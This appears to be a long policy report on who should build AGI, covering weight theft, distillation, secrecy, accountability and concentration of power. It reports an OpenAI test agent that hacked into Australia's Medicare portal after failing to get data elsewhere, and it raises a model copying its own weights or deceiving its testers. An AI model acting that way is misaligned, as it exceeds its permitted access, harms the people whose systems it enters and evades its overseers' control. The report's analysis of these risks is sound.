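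| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, eight independent layers |

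SL4 and SL5, the top two levels, differ in how much effort the attacking state makes. RAND assumes that leading state hackers can carry out an SL4-type operation more than 100 times a year, but that even the most capable states attempt only a handful of SL5-type operations. An AGI's weights would very likely be worth an SL5-type operation.

RAND lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, including bribery, armed break-ins and a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a device. Strong protection against one doesn't make up for weakness against another, so a company with excellent software security could still lose its weights through a blackmailed employee.

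In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet possible and thought developers would probably need help from the national security community to reach it. But its experts disagreed widely about the top levels. Some thought SL3 measures would already stop everyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the best state hackers. The required measures are at least becoming more specific. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first version of a standard for AI data centres.

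*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, judges that leading companies are probably at about SL3. This matches Anthropic's claim, reported in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, that it is highly protected against most attackers, including organised criminals and corporate spies. Neither the essay nor the company's claim is an independent inspection.

The essay's main concern is models that companies use internally. These may be more capable than anything on sale or have no safeguards, and outsiders rarely examine them. A misaligned model could also try to copy its own weights to another computer, and security rules designed to stop human thieves might not prevent this.

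### The companies' record

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, committed the best-documented theft of AI secrets by an employee. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports that prosecutors said he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding founded a company in China that proposed to train large AI models.

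In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The judge later threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors hadn't shown that he intended or knew that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. Ding's sentence for the thefts was one day short of a year in prison. His lawyer had told the jury that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*.

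The case proves that an employee could take valuable secrets from one of the world's richest technology companies over the course of a year. It doesn't prove that China directed him or that a Chinese developer gained anything, and the files weren't model weights.

Five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that staff had warned the company's leaders about weak security since before ChatGPT came out in 2022, according to the Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. OpenAI kept most of its code in one place, so anyone with access could read the details of projects unrelated to their own work. After an outsider stole details of GPT-4 in 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI researcher, shared a memo entitled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" with some board members.

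More incidents followed in 2026:

- In March, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code.
- In April, unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through access that the company had given to a contractor.
- In July, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI employees' accounts, and reached the company's main store of code.
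- In October, the start-up Cathedral Systems said it had got into Anthropic's internal messages, including some about sensitive details of its models. Anthropic said the data consisted of business contacts and basic account records.

Also in October, federal agents arrested an OpenAI employee and charged him with trying to record private conversations, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The Indian Express reports that the recorder was in an executive conference room and that the engineer had been in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for an AI venture. He has not been convicted. If the charge is true, it shows that protecting a server does little good when someone can listen to the people who run it.

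None of these accounts describes a theft of frontier weights, and OpenAI says it keeps its weights apart from its main code. But RAND warns that victims often take years to discover advanced attacks, and that most of those its experts knew about never became public. Several of the incidents also involved the kinds of attacker SL3 is meant to stop, so even that rating may be generous.

OpenAI has since begun to spend more on security. In August, it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, one person told Reuters, and OpenAI said it was further restricting access to its models' weights. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks competition is the underlying problem, because AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

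### Copying a model by using it

A rival can distil a model without breaking into its developer's systems. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the developers allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

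Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges, each a question and Claude's answer. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for more than 150,000, or about 1% of the total. Some of DeepSeek's questions asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step, which is useful material for training another model to reason.

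The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which an ordinary programmer might easily reach. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns by their similar questions and the timing of their traffic. It traced some accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

These claims come from a company that competes with all three and wants tighter controls on chip exports to China. None of the three had responded when TechInformed reported the story. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its restrictions, which gives the claims some support, but OpenAI is also a competitor.

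In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six Chinese companies and called distillation the core of their development strategy. The agencies have intelligence that companies lack, but they published little that outsiders can check. They also say DeepSeek copied certain models before those models came out, so some of their dates are inconsistent. Their advisory makes it more likely that the copying was widespread, but doesn't show how much of the Chinese companies' progress came from it.

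Whether this is theft is also disputed. Companies routinely use distillation on their own models, and the complaint is mainly that the accused firms broke the terms of service. Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins. Anthropic itself agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

A company can check its customers' identities and block suspicious accounts, but as long as it sells answers, somebody can train on them. The agencies suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. Honest customers whom the company suspects by mistake could then get worse answers without knowing it. A state project that let only a few officials use its AGI would be nearly immune to distillation, but everybody else would lose the benefit of using it.

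### How governments have lost secrets

The Manhattan Project had armed guards, fenced sites and censors who read its scientists' letters, yet historians have identified at least four Soviet spies at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. The most valuable was probably Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British team in 1944. The Americans relied on Britain's assurance that he was trustworthy. In June 1945, a month before the first test, Fuchs gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

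Fuchs didn't confess until January 1950, after the Soviet Union had tested a bomb that closely copied the American design. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet programme a year or two. Theodore Hall, who first approached Soviet intelligence at 19, independently passed on some of the same secrets. Both men acted more from conviction than for money, so checking for debts or bribes would not have exposed them.

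The comparison fits stolen ideas better than stolen weights. Even with the stolen design, the Soviet Union needed four years to build reactors, produce plutonium and assemble a bomb. AGI weights would be a finished product, and a state that already had enough chips could start using them within days.

A later American leak shows how quickly a stolen digital weapon can do damage. In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). How the group got them is not publicly known. In April 2017 it published EternalBlue, which exploits a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had released a fix the month before, but many organisations hadn't installed it.

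Hackers used EternalBlue in two major attacks within about ten weeks. WannaCry, which the American and British governments blamed on North Korea, encrypted files and demanded a ransom. It infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, according to RAND, and disrupted hospitals in England. NotPetya, the work of Russian military hackers, caused more than $10 billion in damage. Both attacks, among the costliest cyberattacks in history, relied partly on a tool developed by one of the world's most secretive agencies. Microsoft could fix the flaw that EternalBlue exploited with a software update, but no single update could protect the world from a stolen AGI.

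In November 2026, attackers broke into a network that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence use to analyse public information. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) relays reports that early signs pointed to China and that the attackers probably used an AI-driven hacking tool. The attack reportedly didn't reach any classified systems, which suggests that isolating sensitive networks protects them fairly well from hackers. Isolation offers much less protection against insiders like Fuchs, who had authorised access.

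### One large target or several smaller ones

A state project would have clear advantages in security. It could vet its staff with the help of intelligence services and use guarded military sites. Because it wouldn't need to serve millions of customers, it could also keep its weights on an isolated network, as SL5 requires. Leaking classified information is a crime even if no foreign government benefits, so prosecutors wouldn't face the problem they had with Ding.

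But as Forethought argued, a single project would be a more valuable target. Suppose, for illustration, that three companies each have a 20% chance of losing their weights to a hostile state in a given year, and that the thefts are independent. The chance of at least one theft is then 49%. A single state project would be safer than the three together even if it attracted enough attacks to raise its own risk to 30%. However, if the government helped each company halve its risk to 10%, the chance of at least one theft would fall to 27%, slightly below the single project's 30%.

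AI companies share suppliers and software, so one flaw could expose all of them at once. But a thief would gain less from robbing the third-best company than from robbing a merged project that held all the companies' work. RAND's experts disagreed on whether a developer would have to cut access to its weights to a few dozen people. If a merged project let the staff of all three companies see one another's work, a single spy could learn far more there than at any one company.

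A state could probably secure several companies without owning them. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to bring American AI systems up to that level. Defence contractors already keep government secrets under official supervision, though not always successfully. In 2016, the Chinese businessman Su Bin admitted conspiring to steal data on military aircraft from Boeing and other American companies.

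The main difficulty is that companies would have to work differently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the two highest levels of protection for ideas to require isolated buildings, intensive vetting and restrictions on travel, remote work and communication. Some of these measures could take years. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that even a safety-minded company shouldn't adopt SL5 alone, partly because less careful companies would then pressure it to hurry. A law covering all leading developers would reduce that pressure.

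A company could also protect only its most dangerous models this strictly. *Closing the AI Security Gap* suggests starting with models for internal use, at about SL4. A company might keep its strongest model at an isolated site and sell a weaker one over the internet, which would limit what customers could distil. The company would lose revenue from its strongest model, so it might want the government to pay for part of the work.

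A company that gets security help from its government is still exposed to that government. RAND notes that companies will find it much harder to secure their weights if their own country's intelligence services use state power against domestic organisations. A Chinese developer could hardly keep its weights from the Chinese government, and an American company whose data centre was run by government guards would struggle to refuse the US government.

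### Open projects have little to steal

An open community that publishes everything has no weights to guard, so it doesn't need clearances or secret sites, and it can accept help from anyone. But it also can't keep a lead, because a hostile government would get the AGI on the same day as everyone else. The countries with the most chips could then make the most use of it. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* estimates that the US has about 16 times China's AI computing power, so publishing American weights would end the US's exclusive access to them but not its advantage in computing power.

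An open project must still prevent sabotage. In 2024, an engineer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a small open-source program that many Linux systems rely on. A contributor had inserted it after spending about two years gaining the maintainers' trust. The public code helped the engineer find it, but he started looking only because logins had become slightly slow. A backdoor in an AI model might be much harder to find, because nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads code.

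An open project that wanted to test its weights before releasing them would also need to keep them secret during testing. It would face the same thieves as a company, probably with much less money for security.

### What secrecy does to safety

Secrecy can keep a project's own workers from noticing danger. Workers at the Manhattan Project's plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, purified uranium without knowing what it was for. As the physicist Richard Feynman later told the story, a visiting colleague found that they were storing it in quantities that could have started a deadly chain reaction. The officers in charge knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, but didn't know that a smaller amount is dangerous when dissolved in water. Feynman had to explain the physics to the staff, against the usual secrecy rules, before they could make the plant safe.

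Compartmentalisation could cause the same problem in an AGI project. One team might see a model deceive its testers while another saw it looking for ways onto the internet, and neither would know enough to connect the two. The safety staff would need to know about work across the whole project, which would also make them valuable targets for foreign spies.

Outside testers create a similar conflict, because they can find faults the developer has missed, but each tester is another possible source of leaks. The unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. Developers can reduce the risk by having testers work at a secure site, and RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, has studied how to give them secure access. A classified project could also use outside testers, but would probably choose them from a smaller group. It would also decide what they could publish,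 which would make it harder for legislators to learn about problems.

Philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) argues that openness about safety methods and a project's goals is probably good in both the short and the long run. Bostrom is less sure about publishing source code and scientific advances, and possibly about revealing how capable a system is. These forms of openness mostly help people at first, because others can use and build on the results. But close to the arrival of very advanced AI, they could tighten the race to build it.

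Keeping capabilities research secret can help safety by preserving a developer's lead, but only if the developer uses that lead for safety work. Suppose a safety method delays a model by four months. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States leads China by six and a half months, and a developer with that lead could use the method and still finish first. If it had published its best ideas and its lead had shrunk to one month, using the method would put it behind its rival.

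Bostrom also sees long-term benefits in openness. It could stop one group from monopolising advanced AI and let more people watch what developers are doing. He adds that whether openness is desirable may depend on whose interests count. People alive today might gain a lot from faster progress, for example through cures for diseases they already have, while future generations would gain more from a slower and safer transition.

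His distinction is harder to apply in practice, because safety research can also make models more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began largely as research into making AI do what people want. It then helped turn language models into popular products such as ChatGPT. A company or government that wanted to hide its progress could therefore keep much of its safety work secret, and other developers might repeat a dangerous mistake it had already learned to avoid.

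Rivals have sometimes shared safety knowledge while keeping their weapons secret. In the 1960s, American officials openly described the coded locks that prevented unauthorised use of their nuclear weapons, partly because they hoped the Soviet Union would adopt similar ones. They could explain the idea without revealing how to build a better bomb. An AI developer could likewise publish a test for deception, or a warning about a failed training method, without publishing the model.

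Secrecy about how far a project has got could make teams take fewer risks or more. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, teams take fewer risks when they don't know one another's capabilities. But real governments may assume the worst about their rivals instead of calculating calmly, as the teams in the model do. In the late 1950s, many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was building long-range missiles much faster than the US. Satellite photographs helped intelligence analysts conclude in 1961 that the Soviet Union had at most a few dozen launchers, far fewer than forecast. By then, fear of a "missile gap" had helped to speed up the American programme.

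A secret state AGI project could provoke the same reaction, since China would have to guess how close it was to success. Companies reveal more through the models they sell, although their unreleased models could cause similar fears. A government could let foreign inspectors count the chips in its data centres without showing them its code or weights. Other governments would then have a limit on how large the project could be, but they still wouldn't know what the chips were doing.

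## Who could hold each kind of developer to account?

Anyone can inspect an open community's work, but nobody can stop people from using a model once the community publishes it. A government project answers in principle to voters, courts and a legislature, but secrecy and legal immunity can prevent all three from holding it to account for decades. Companies fall somewhere in between. Courts and regulators can punish them, and new laws require them to disclose more, but most penalties are small and no American agency has a clear legal power to stop a training run.

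Accountability depends on who can see what the developer does, who can stop it, who can punish it, and who compensates the people it harms.

| Question | Company | Government project | Open community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see what it does? | Staff, directors, invited testers and, to a limited extent, regulators | Officials with clearance and some legislators | Anyone |
| Who can stop it? | Its directors, or a government that blocks sales | The head of government, or a legislature that cuts its funds | Whoever provides the money or computers, but only before release |
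| Who can punish it? | Courts, regulators and customers | Voters, and courts where the government has no immunity | Courts, if they can find somebody responsible |
| Who compensates victims? | The company, up to what it owns | Taxpayers, if the government agrees to pay | Often nobody, unless a business supplied the model |

### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, so their directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. This duty is hard to enforce because Delaware, where both are incorporated, lets only shareholders sue directors for neglecting the purpose, and in a private company they need at least 2% of the shares. The people the purpose is supposed to protect cannot sue. Each company has therefore given a separate body power over its board.

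The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit from which OpenAI grew, can appoint and remove all the company's directors. It kept this right when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, although it received only about 26% of the shares. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities on the public's behalf, let the restructuring go ahead on conditions. On safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns. The foundation's safety committee can also order the company to hold back a model.

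Few companies have such strong formal oversight, but almost the same people sat on both boards at the time, so the foundation's directors were largely supervising themselves. The agreement required the foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors who weren't also on the company's board.

OpenAI's directors have used their power against its management once, when they dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board. The legal right to stop a company may be of little use if its staff and investors side with the person in charge.

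The attorneys general could also relax their conditions. Fortune (2026) quotes one observer who wouldn't be surprised to see OpenAI ask for this if its structure makes it hard to go public at a good price.

### Anthropic's trust and its stock market listing

Anthropic gave a similar role to its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who were Anthropic's outside lawyers, describe the trust in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* as a group of experts who would gradually gain the power to elect a majority of the company's directors. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, it has five seats, and its rules are meant to keep trustees from having any financial interest in the company. The trust now elects four of the seven directors.

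When Anthropic filed its prospectus in October 2026, the trust had one empty seat and four trustees: Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. None of the four became known for work on AI safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not a safety body.

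Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after a sale that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains the new kind of share that the prospectus created for the seven co-founders. They jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide. Public shareholders split the other 49.9%, however many shares they buy.

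Any four of Anthropic's founders can decide how to cast the founders' 50.1% of the votes. If the founders can't reach a majority, those votes follow the public vote. Issuing new shares doesn't dilute the 50.1%, and it lapses only after the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists the founders' ordinary shares, which come to roughly a tenth of the company. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, but they would still keep their voting majority.

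The founders' share also determines who fills the three board seats that the trust doesn't fill. Before the listing, ordinary shareholders elected two of those directors and holders of preferred shares elected the third, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The trust has kept its majority, so the directors it chooses could in principle outvote the founders and dismiss Dario Amodei. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust itself can only choose and remove directors.

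It is less clear whether anyone can overrule the trust. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that shareholders could apparently change or abolish it, and Fortune reported in June that a supermajority of investors could end it. In October, loops found no such power in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which isn't public. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If he is right, the people with final authority know the models well but also have much of their wealth in the company.

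The listing does let outsiders see more. Anthropic must now publish regular financial reports, and investors can sue over false statements in them. Shareholders also need a much smaller stake to sue over the company's public purpose. In a listed Delaware company, $2 million worth of shares is enough, whereas the 2% stake required before the listing would have cost about $22 billion at the offer price. A pension fund could therefore test Anthropic's promises in court, but it would probably struggle to win, because Delaware law protects directors who make an informed decision in which they have no personal interest.

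The trust's directors also have to keep the company solvent. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, and it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the sale. The directors could therefore afford to hold back a model for some months, but holding back several for years would be much harder.

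### How Australia learned about the Medicare breach

The limits of outside oversight were clear in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending in an internal test. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it hacked into a portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved public and non-public files.

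The dates come from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament, as reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and from KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026).

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
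| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw the agent used | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it | 97 |

For nearly three months, only OpenAI was in a position to tell Australia what had happened. The attack on Hugging Face prompted OpenAI to review billions of test and training runs. It found the breach during that review, then waited another four weeks to report it. OpenAI said it had been "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. That explains some of the delay, but the Australian agency confirmed the flaw within five days of receiving OpenAI's email.

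OpenAI sent the email to an address for security tips from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed it for almost 36 hours. Albanese called both the delay and the form of the notice unacceptable. His own government then took nine days to pass the news to his office. Australians know about this second delay because a senator, Fatima Payman, asked for the documents and the government released almost 100 pages. Parliament has no comparable power over a company in San Francisco.

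Australia could protect itself by closing the portal and moving the data, but it couldn't stop OpenAI from running more agents. Punishing the company may also be difficult. A government taskforce is considering whether OpenAI committed a crime, but hacking laws generally require that someone intended to gain access without permission. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, acknowledged that nobody had asked the agent to do so. The taskforce will also examine whether the law is suitable for AI.

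We can learn little about compensation from the breach, because it did little damage. Marles called the impact "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. So OpenAI also had little to lose by reporting the breach promptly. A company would have a much stronger reason to delay if its agent had copied millions of medical files.

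### What the law requires of companies

Three laws place safety duties directly on developers of the most capable models.

| Law | When it applies | Main duties | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
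| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion between July and September, or $1 million about every eight minutes. A European fine of 3% of its revenue for the first nine months alone would be around $1 billion, enough for shareholders to notice. The European Commission can also restrict a model in the EU market or withdraw it, but it cannot stop a company from training or using a model elsewhere.

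If OpenAI had been required to report the Medicare breach within 15 days of recording it, Australia would have heard by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. But California's law probably doesn't cover such a breach, because its definition of a critical incident focuses on deaths and injuries, catastrophic risks, and models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways. Companies also report to a Californian agency, which has no duty to warn foreign governments.

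Other laws regulate the organisations that use AI. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers, and required them to tell workers when they use it in decisions such as hiring. Such laws would affect an AGI developer mainly through its customers. Congress could override the state laws, and a weak federal law could leave developers with fewer duties than they have now.

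The White House accord of September 2026 covers more of the right subjects, including internal controls and outside auditors, than some of these laws do. But it is voluntary, and nobody can take a company to court for ignoring it. It may still help journalists and investors, who can compare what a company signed with what it does.

People harmed by AI can also sue the developer. To prove negligence, they must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm, but most of the evidence is inside the company. Strict liability would remove the need to prove a lack of care by making the developer pay however careful it had been, as American courts often require of companies that use explosives.

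The EU has moved in this direction with its new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a defective AI system won't have to prove that the company was careless, and courts can order the company to hand over evidence. The directive covers injuries, damaged property and lost personal data, but not an organisation's costs after a hacking attack, so Services Australia would have no claim under such a law.

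### Evaluators inside the companies

Laws and lawsuits depend on somebody finding out what happened. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to employees'. Such an evaluator might have found the Medicare breach before OpenAI's own review did, or at least known about it during the four weeks before the email.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally keeps at least two inspectors at every nuclear power plant. They can walk through the site and read its records, and their agency can order the plant to shut down. An AI evaluator, by contrast, can only observe and report. If a company ignores a warning, the evaluator's main options are to resign or tell the public, and a confidentiality agreement might prevent them from telling the public.

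It is also difficult to keep evaluators independent of the developer. The US aviation regulator let Boeing's own employees carry out much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX. After two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, congressional investigators found that Boeing had unduly pressured some of those employees. AI evaluators who work for an outside organisation are more independent, but a company that chooses its own evaluators can pick friendly ones or drop them after a bad report.

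A law could fix most of this by letting a public agency choose the evaluators, pay them from a fee on the companies and protect what they publish.

### How little Congress knew about the atomic bomb

Voters can remove a government, a legislature can refuse to fund its projects, and courts can declare its actions illegal. No company faces all three of these checks. But people can use them only if they know what the government is doing, and a government could hide an AGI project from most of them, as the United States did with the Manhattan Project.

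The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, and the War Department hid the early spending in general budget lines. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who led a committee on waste in war production, began asking about a huge plant in Washington State. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told him it was part of a secret project, and Truman agreed to stop asking. In February 1944 officials told three leaders of the House of Representatives what the money was for, and a few senior senators learned in June. By then, construction of the main plants was well under way. Most members of Congress voted for the money without knowing about the bomb. Truman received a full briefing only on 25 April 1945, almost two weeks after becoming president.

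Wartime explains much of this secrecy, and Congress has since set up permanent intelligence committees, which are an improvement but don't always work. For years, the National Security Agency secretly collected records of most Americans' phone calls. Some legislators knew but couldn't discuss it in public. In March 2013 a senator asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the agency collected data on millions of Americans, and Clapper denied it. Three months later, the contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents that showed it did. An appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law didn't authorise the collection, and Congress ended it that year.

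Courts and Congress did stop the programme, but only after Snowden leaked details of it, for which prosecutors charged him with serious crimes. An AGI project might move too quickly for this kind of correction. If it went from human-level AI to something far more capable within a year, legislators would have only a few months to learn about a problem, understand it and pass a law.

Government bodies may also escape punishment even when the facts are public. Konisky and Teodoro found that regulators were less likely to fine public power plants and hospitals than private ones that had broken the same law. A government AGI project would have a further defence in national security, which those plants and hospitals could not claim.

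### Suing a government

Americans can't sue their federal government without its consent. Congress has consented to many ordinary injury claims, but not to claims over policy choices. In 1984 a judge awarded damages in ten cases over the Nevada nuclear tests because officials had failed to properly warn and protect people living downwind. An appeals court overturned the decision three years later, ruling that officials had been making policy choices. Congress offered $50,000 to some of the cancer victims in 1990, almost 40 years after the first test.

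Secrecy can defeat a lawsuit even when the government has agreed to be sued. After a military aircraft crashed in Georgia in 1948, the widows of three civilian engineers sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, saying the report would reveal secret equipment, and in 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the refusal. The report, made public decades later, described poor maintenance and contained little about the secret equipment. The victims of an AGI accident could face the same obstacle, because almost any record of how the system failed would contain details useful to a rival.

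People abroad would have even less recourse. If a US government agent had broken into Australia's Medicare portal, Albanese could have complained to the president. But Australians can't vote in American elections, and their courts usually can't try a foreign government for its official acts.

If Congress created a state project, it could reduce these problems by waiving the government's immunity and setting up a fund that paid victims without asking them to prove fault. It set up a similar program for vaccine injuries in 1986. A small tax on each dose pays for the compensation, and a special court decides the claims. But a fund could compensate people only for accidents they knew about.

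### Who answers for a model that everyone has?

An open community has no classified files and few trade secrets. Outsiders can read its code, search its training data and sometimes follow its discussions as they happen. They can often find out why a model behaves badly, while a company's customers could only guess. Users who dislike how a project is run can copy it and continue without its leaders. This gives the leaders of ordinary software projects a reason to listen to users, but it would put less pressure on the leaders of an AGI project, because those who left would need enough chips to train the next version.

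The owner of the computers can refuse to continue and a funder can withdraw before release, but neither can recall the model afterwards. Some communities attach rules to their models. For example, the licence of the language model BLOOM forbids a list of harmful uses. A business with a reputation to protect may obey such a licence, and the developers could sue if it didn't, but a criminal would ignore it.

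Responsibility becomes harder to trace as a model passes from one person to another. Suppose a community publishes a model, an anonymous user removes its safeguards and shares the altered copy, and a gang uses that copy to attack a hospital. The gang is guilty, but police may never find it, and the hospital might not find the anonymous user either. The hospital could sue the original developers, but it would have to show that they had been careless and should have expected this kind of harm. Even if it won, volunteers and small non-profits couldn't pay much.

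The European Union's new product liability rules protect volunteers by exempting free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside any commercial activity. But a company that builds the software into a product it sells is liable for defects, so most consumers still have a remedy. A patient, for example, could claim against the maker of a medical device. The rules do little for people whom a stranger attacks with a model that nobody sold.

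The AI Act also exempts some open-source models from paperwork, but the most powerful ones have the same safety duties as closed models. California's law is looser, because only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have to publish a safety framework. A community with a donated supercomputer could cross the law's computing threshold but be exempt because it earns almost nothing. A government could cover such communities by basing duties on what a model can do, regardless of its developer's revenue.

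### Whom does the public trust?

Polls don't show clear public support for any kind of developer. In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked more than 5,000 American adults how confident they were that companies would develop and use AI responsibly. About 59% had little or no confidence, and 62% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively. Because the question about government covered regulating AI rather than building it, the results don't show whether people would rather have a government or a company build AGI.

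In *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans how much confidence they had in various groups to develop AI in the public's interest. University researchers and the US military ranked highest, each with the confidence of about half the respondents. Technology companies ranked slightly lower overall, and Facebook ranked lowest. The answers suggest that people distinguish between parts of the state and between companies, so a general question about "government" or "business" may hide these differences.

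That survey took place in 2018, before ChatGPT and before AI agents had broken into computer systems. Neither poll asked about open-source communities, and university researchers are only a rough substitute because many never publish a model's weights. Few respondents had probably thought much about who should control AGI, and their answers might well change if a pollster first explained that a military project would be secret or that nobody can take back an open model once it is released.

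## Which arrangement would put the most power in the fewest hands?

A secret government AGI project would probably put the most power in the fewest hands, because a few officials who already command an army and a police force would also control the best AI. A company far ahead of its rivals would come next. Publishing the weights would stop anyone from monopolising the model, but whoever had the most chips could still do far more with it than everyone else. Power is probably most widely spread when several companies compete and the government regulates them without owning their models. In 2026, a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic tested how well a company can resist the government under that arrangement.

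### Why rulers and owners need other people

Soldiers, officials and workers can stop a ruler by refusing to obey. In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist politician, chancellor of Germany. Civil servants refused his orders, workers went on strike, and Kapp gave up within days. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. Some commanders didn't carry out orders to drag legislators out, and parliament voted against martial law within three hours.

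Company owners have the same problem on a smaller scale. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and Google decided not to renew it.

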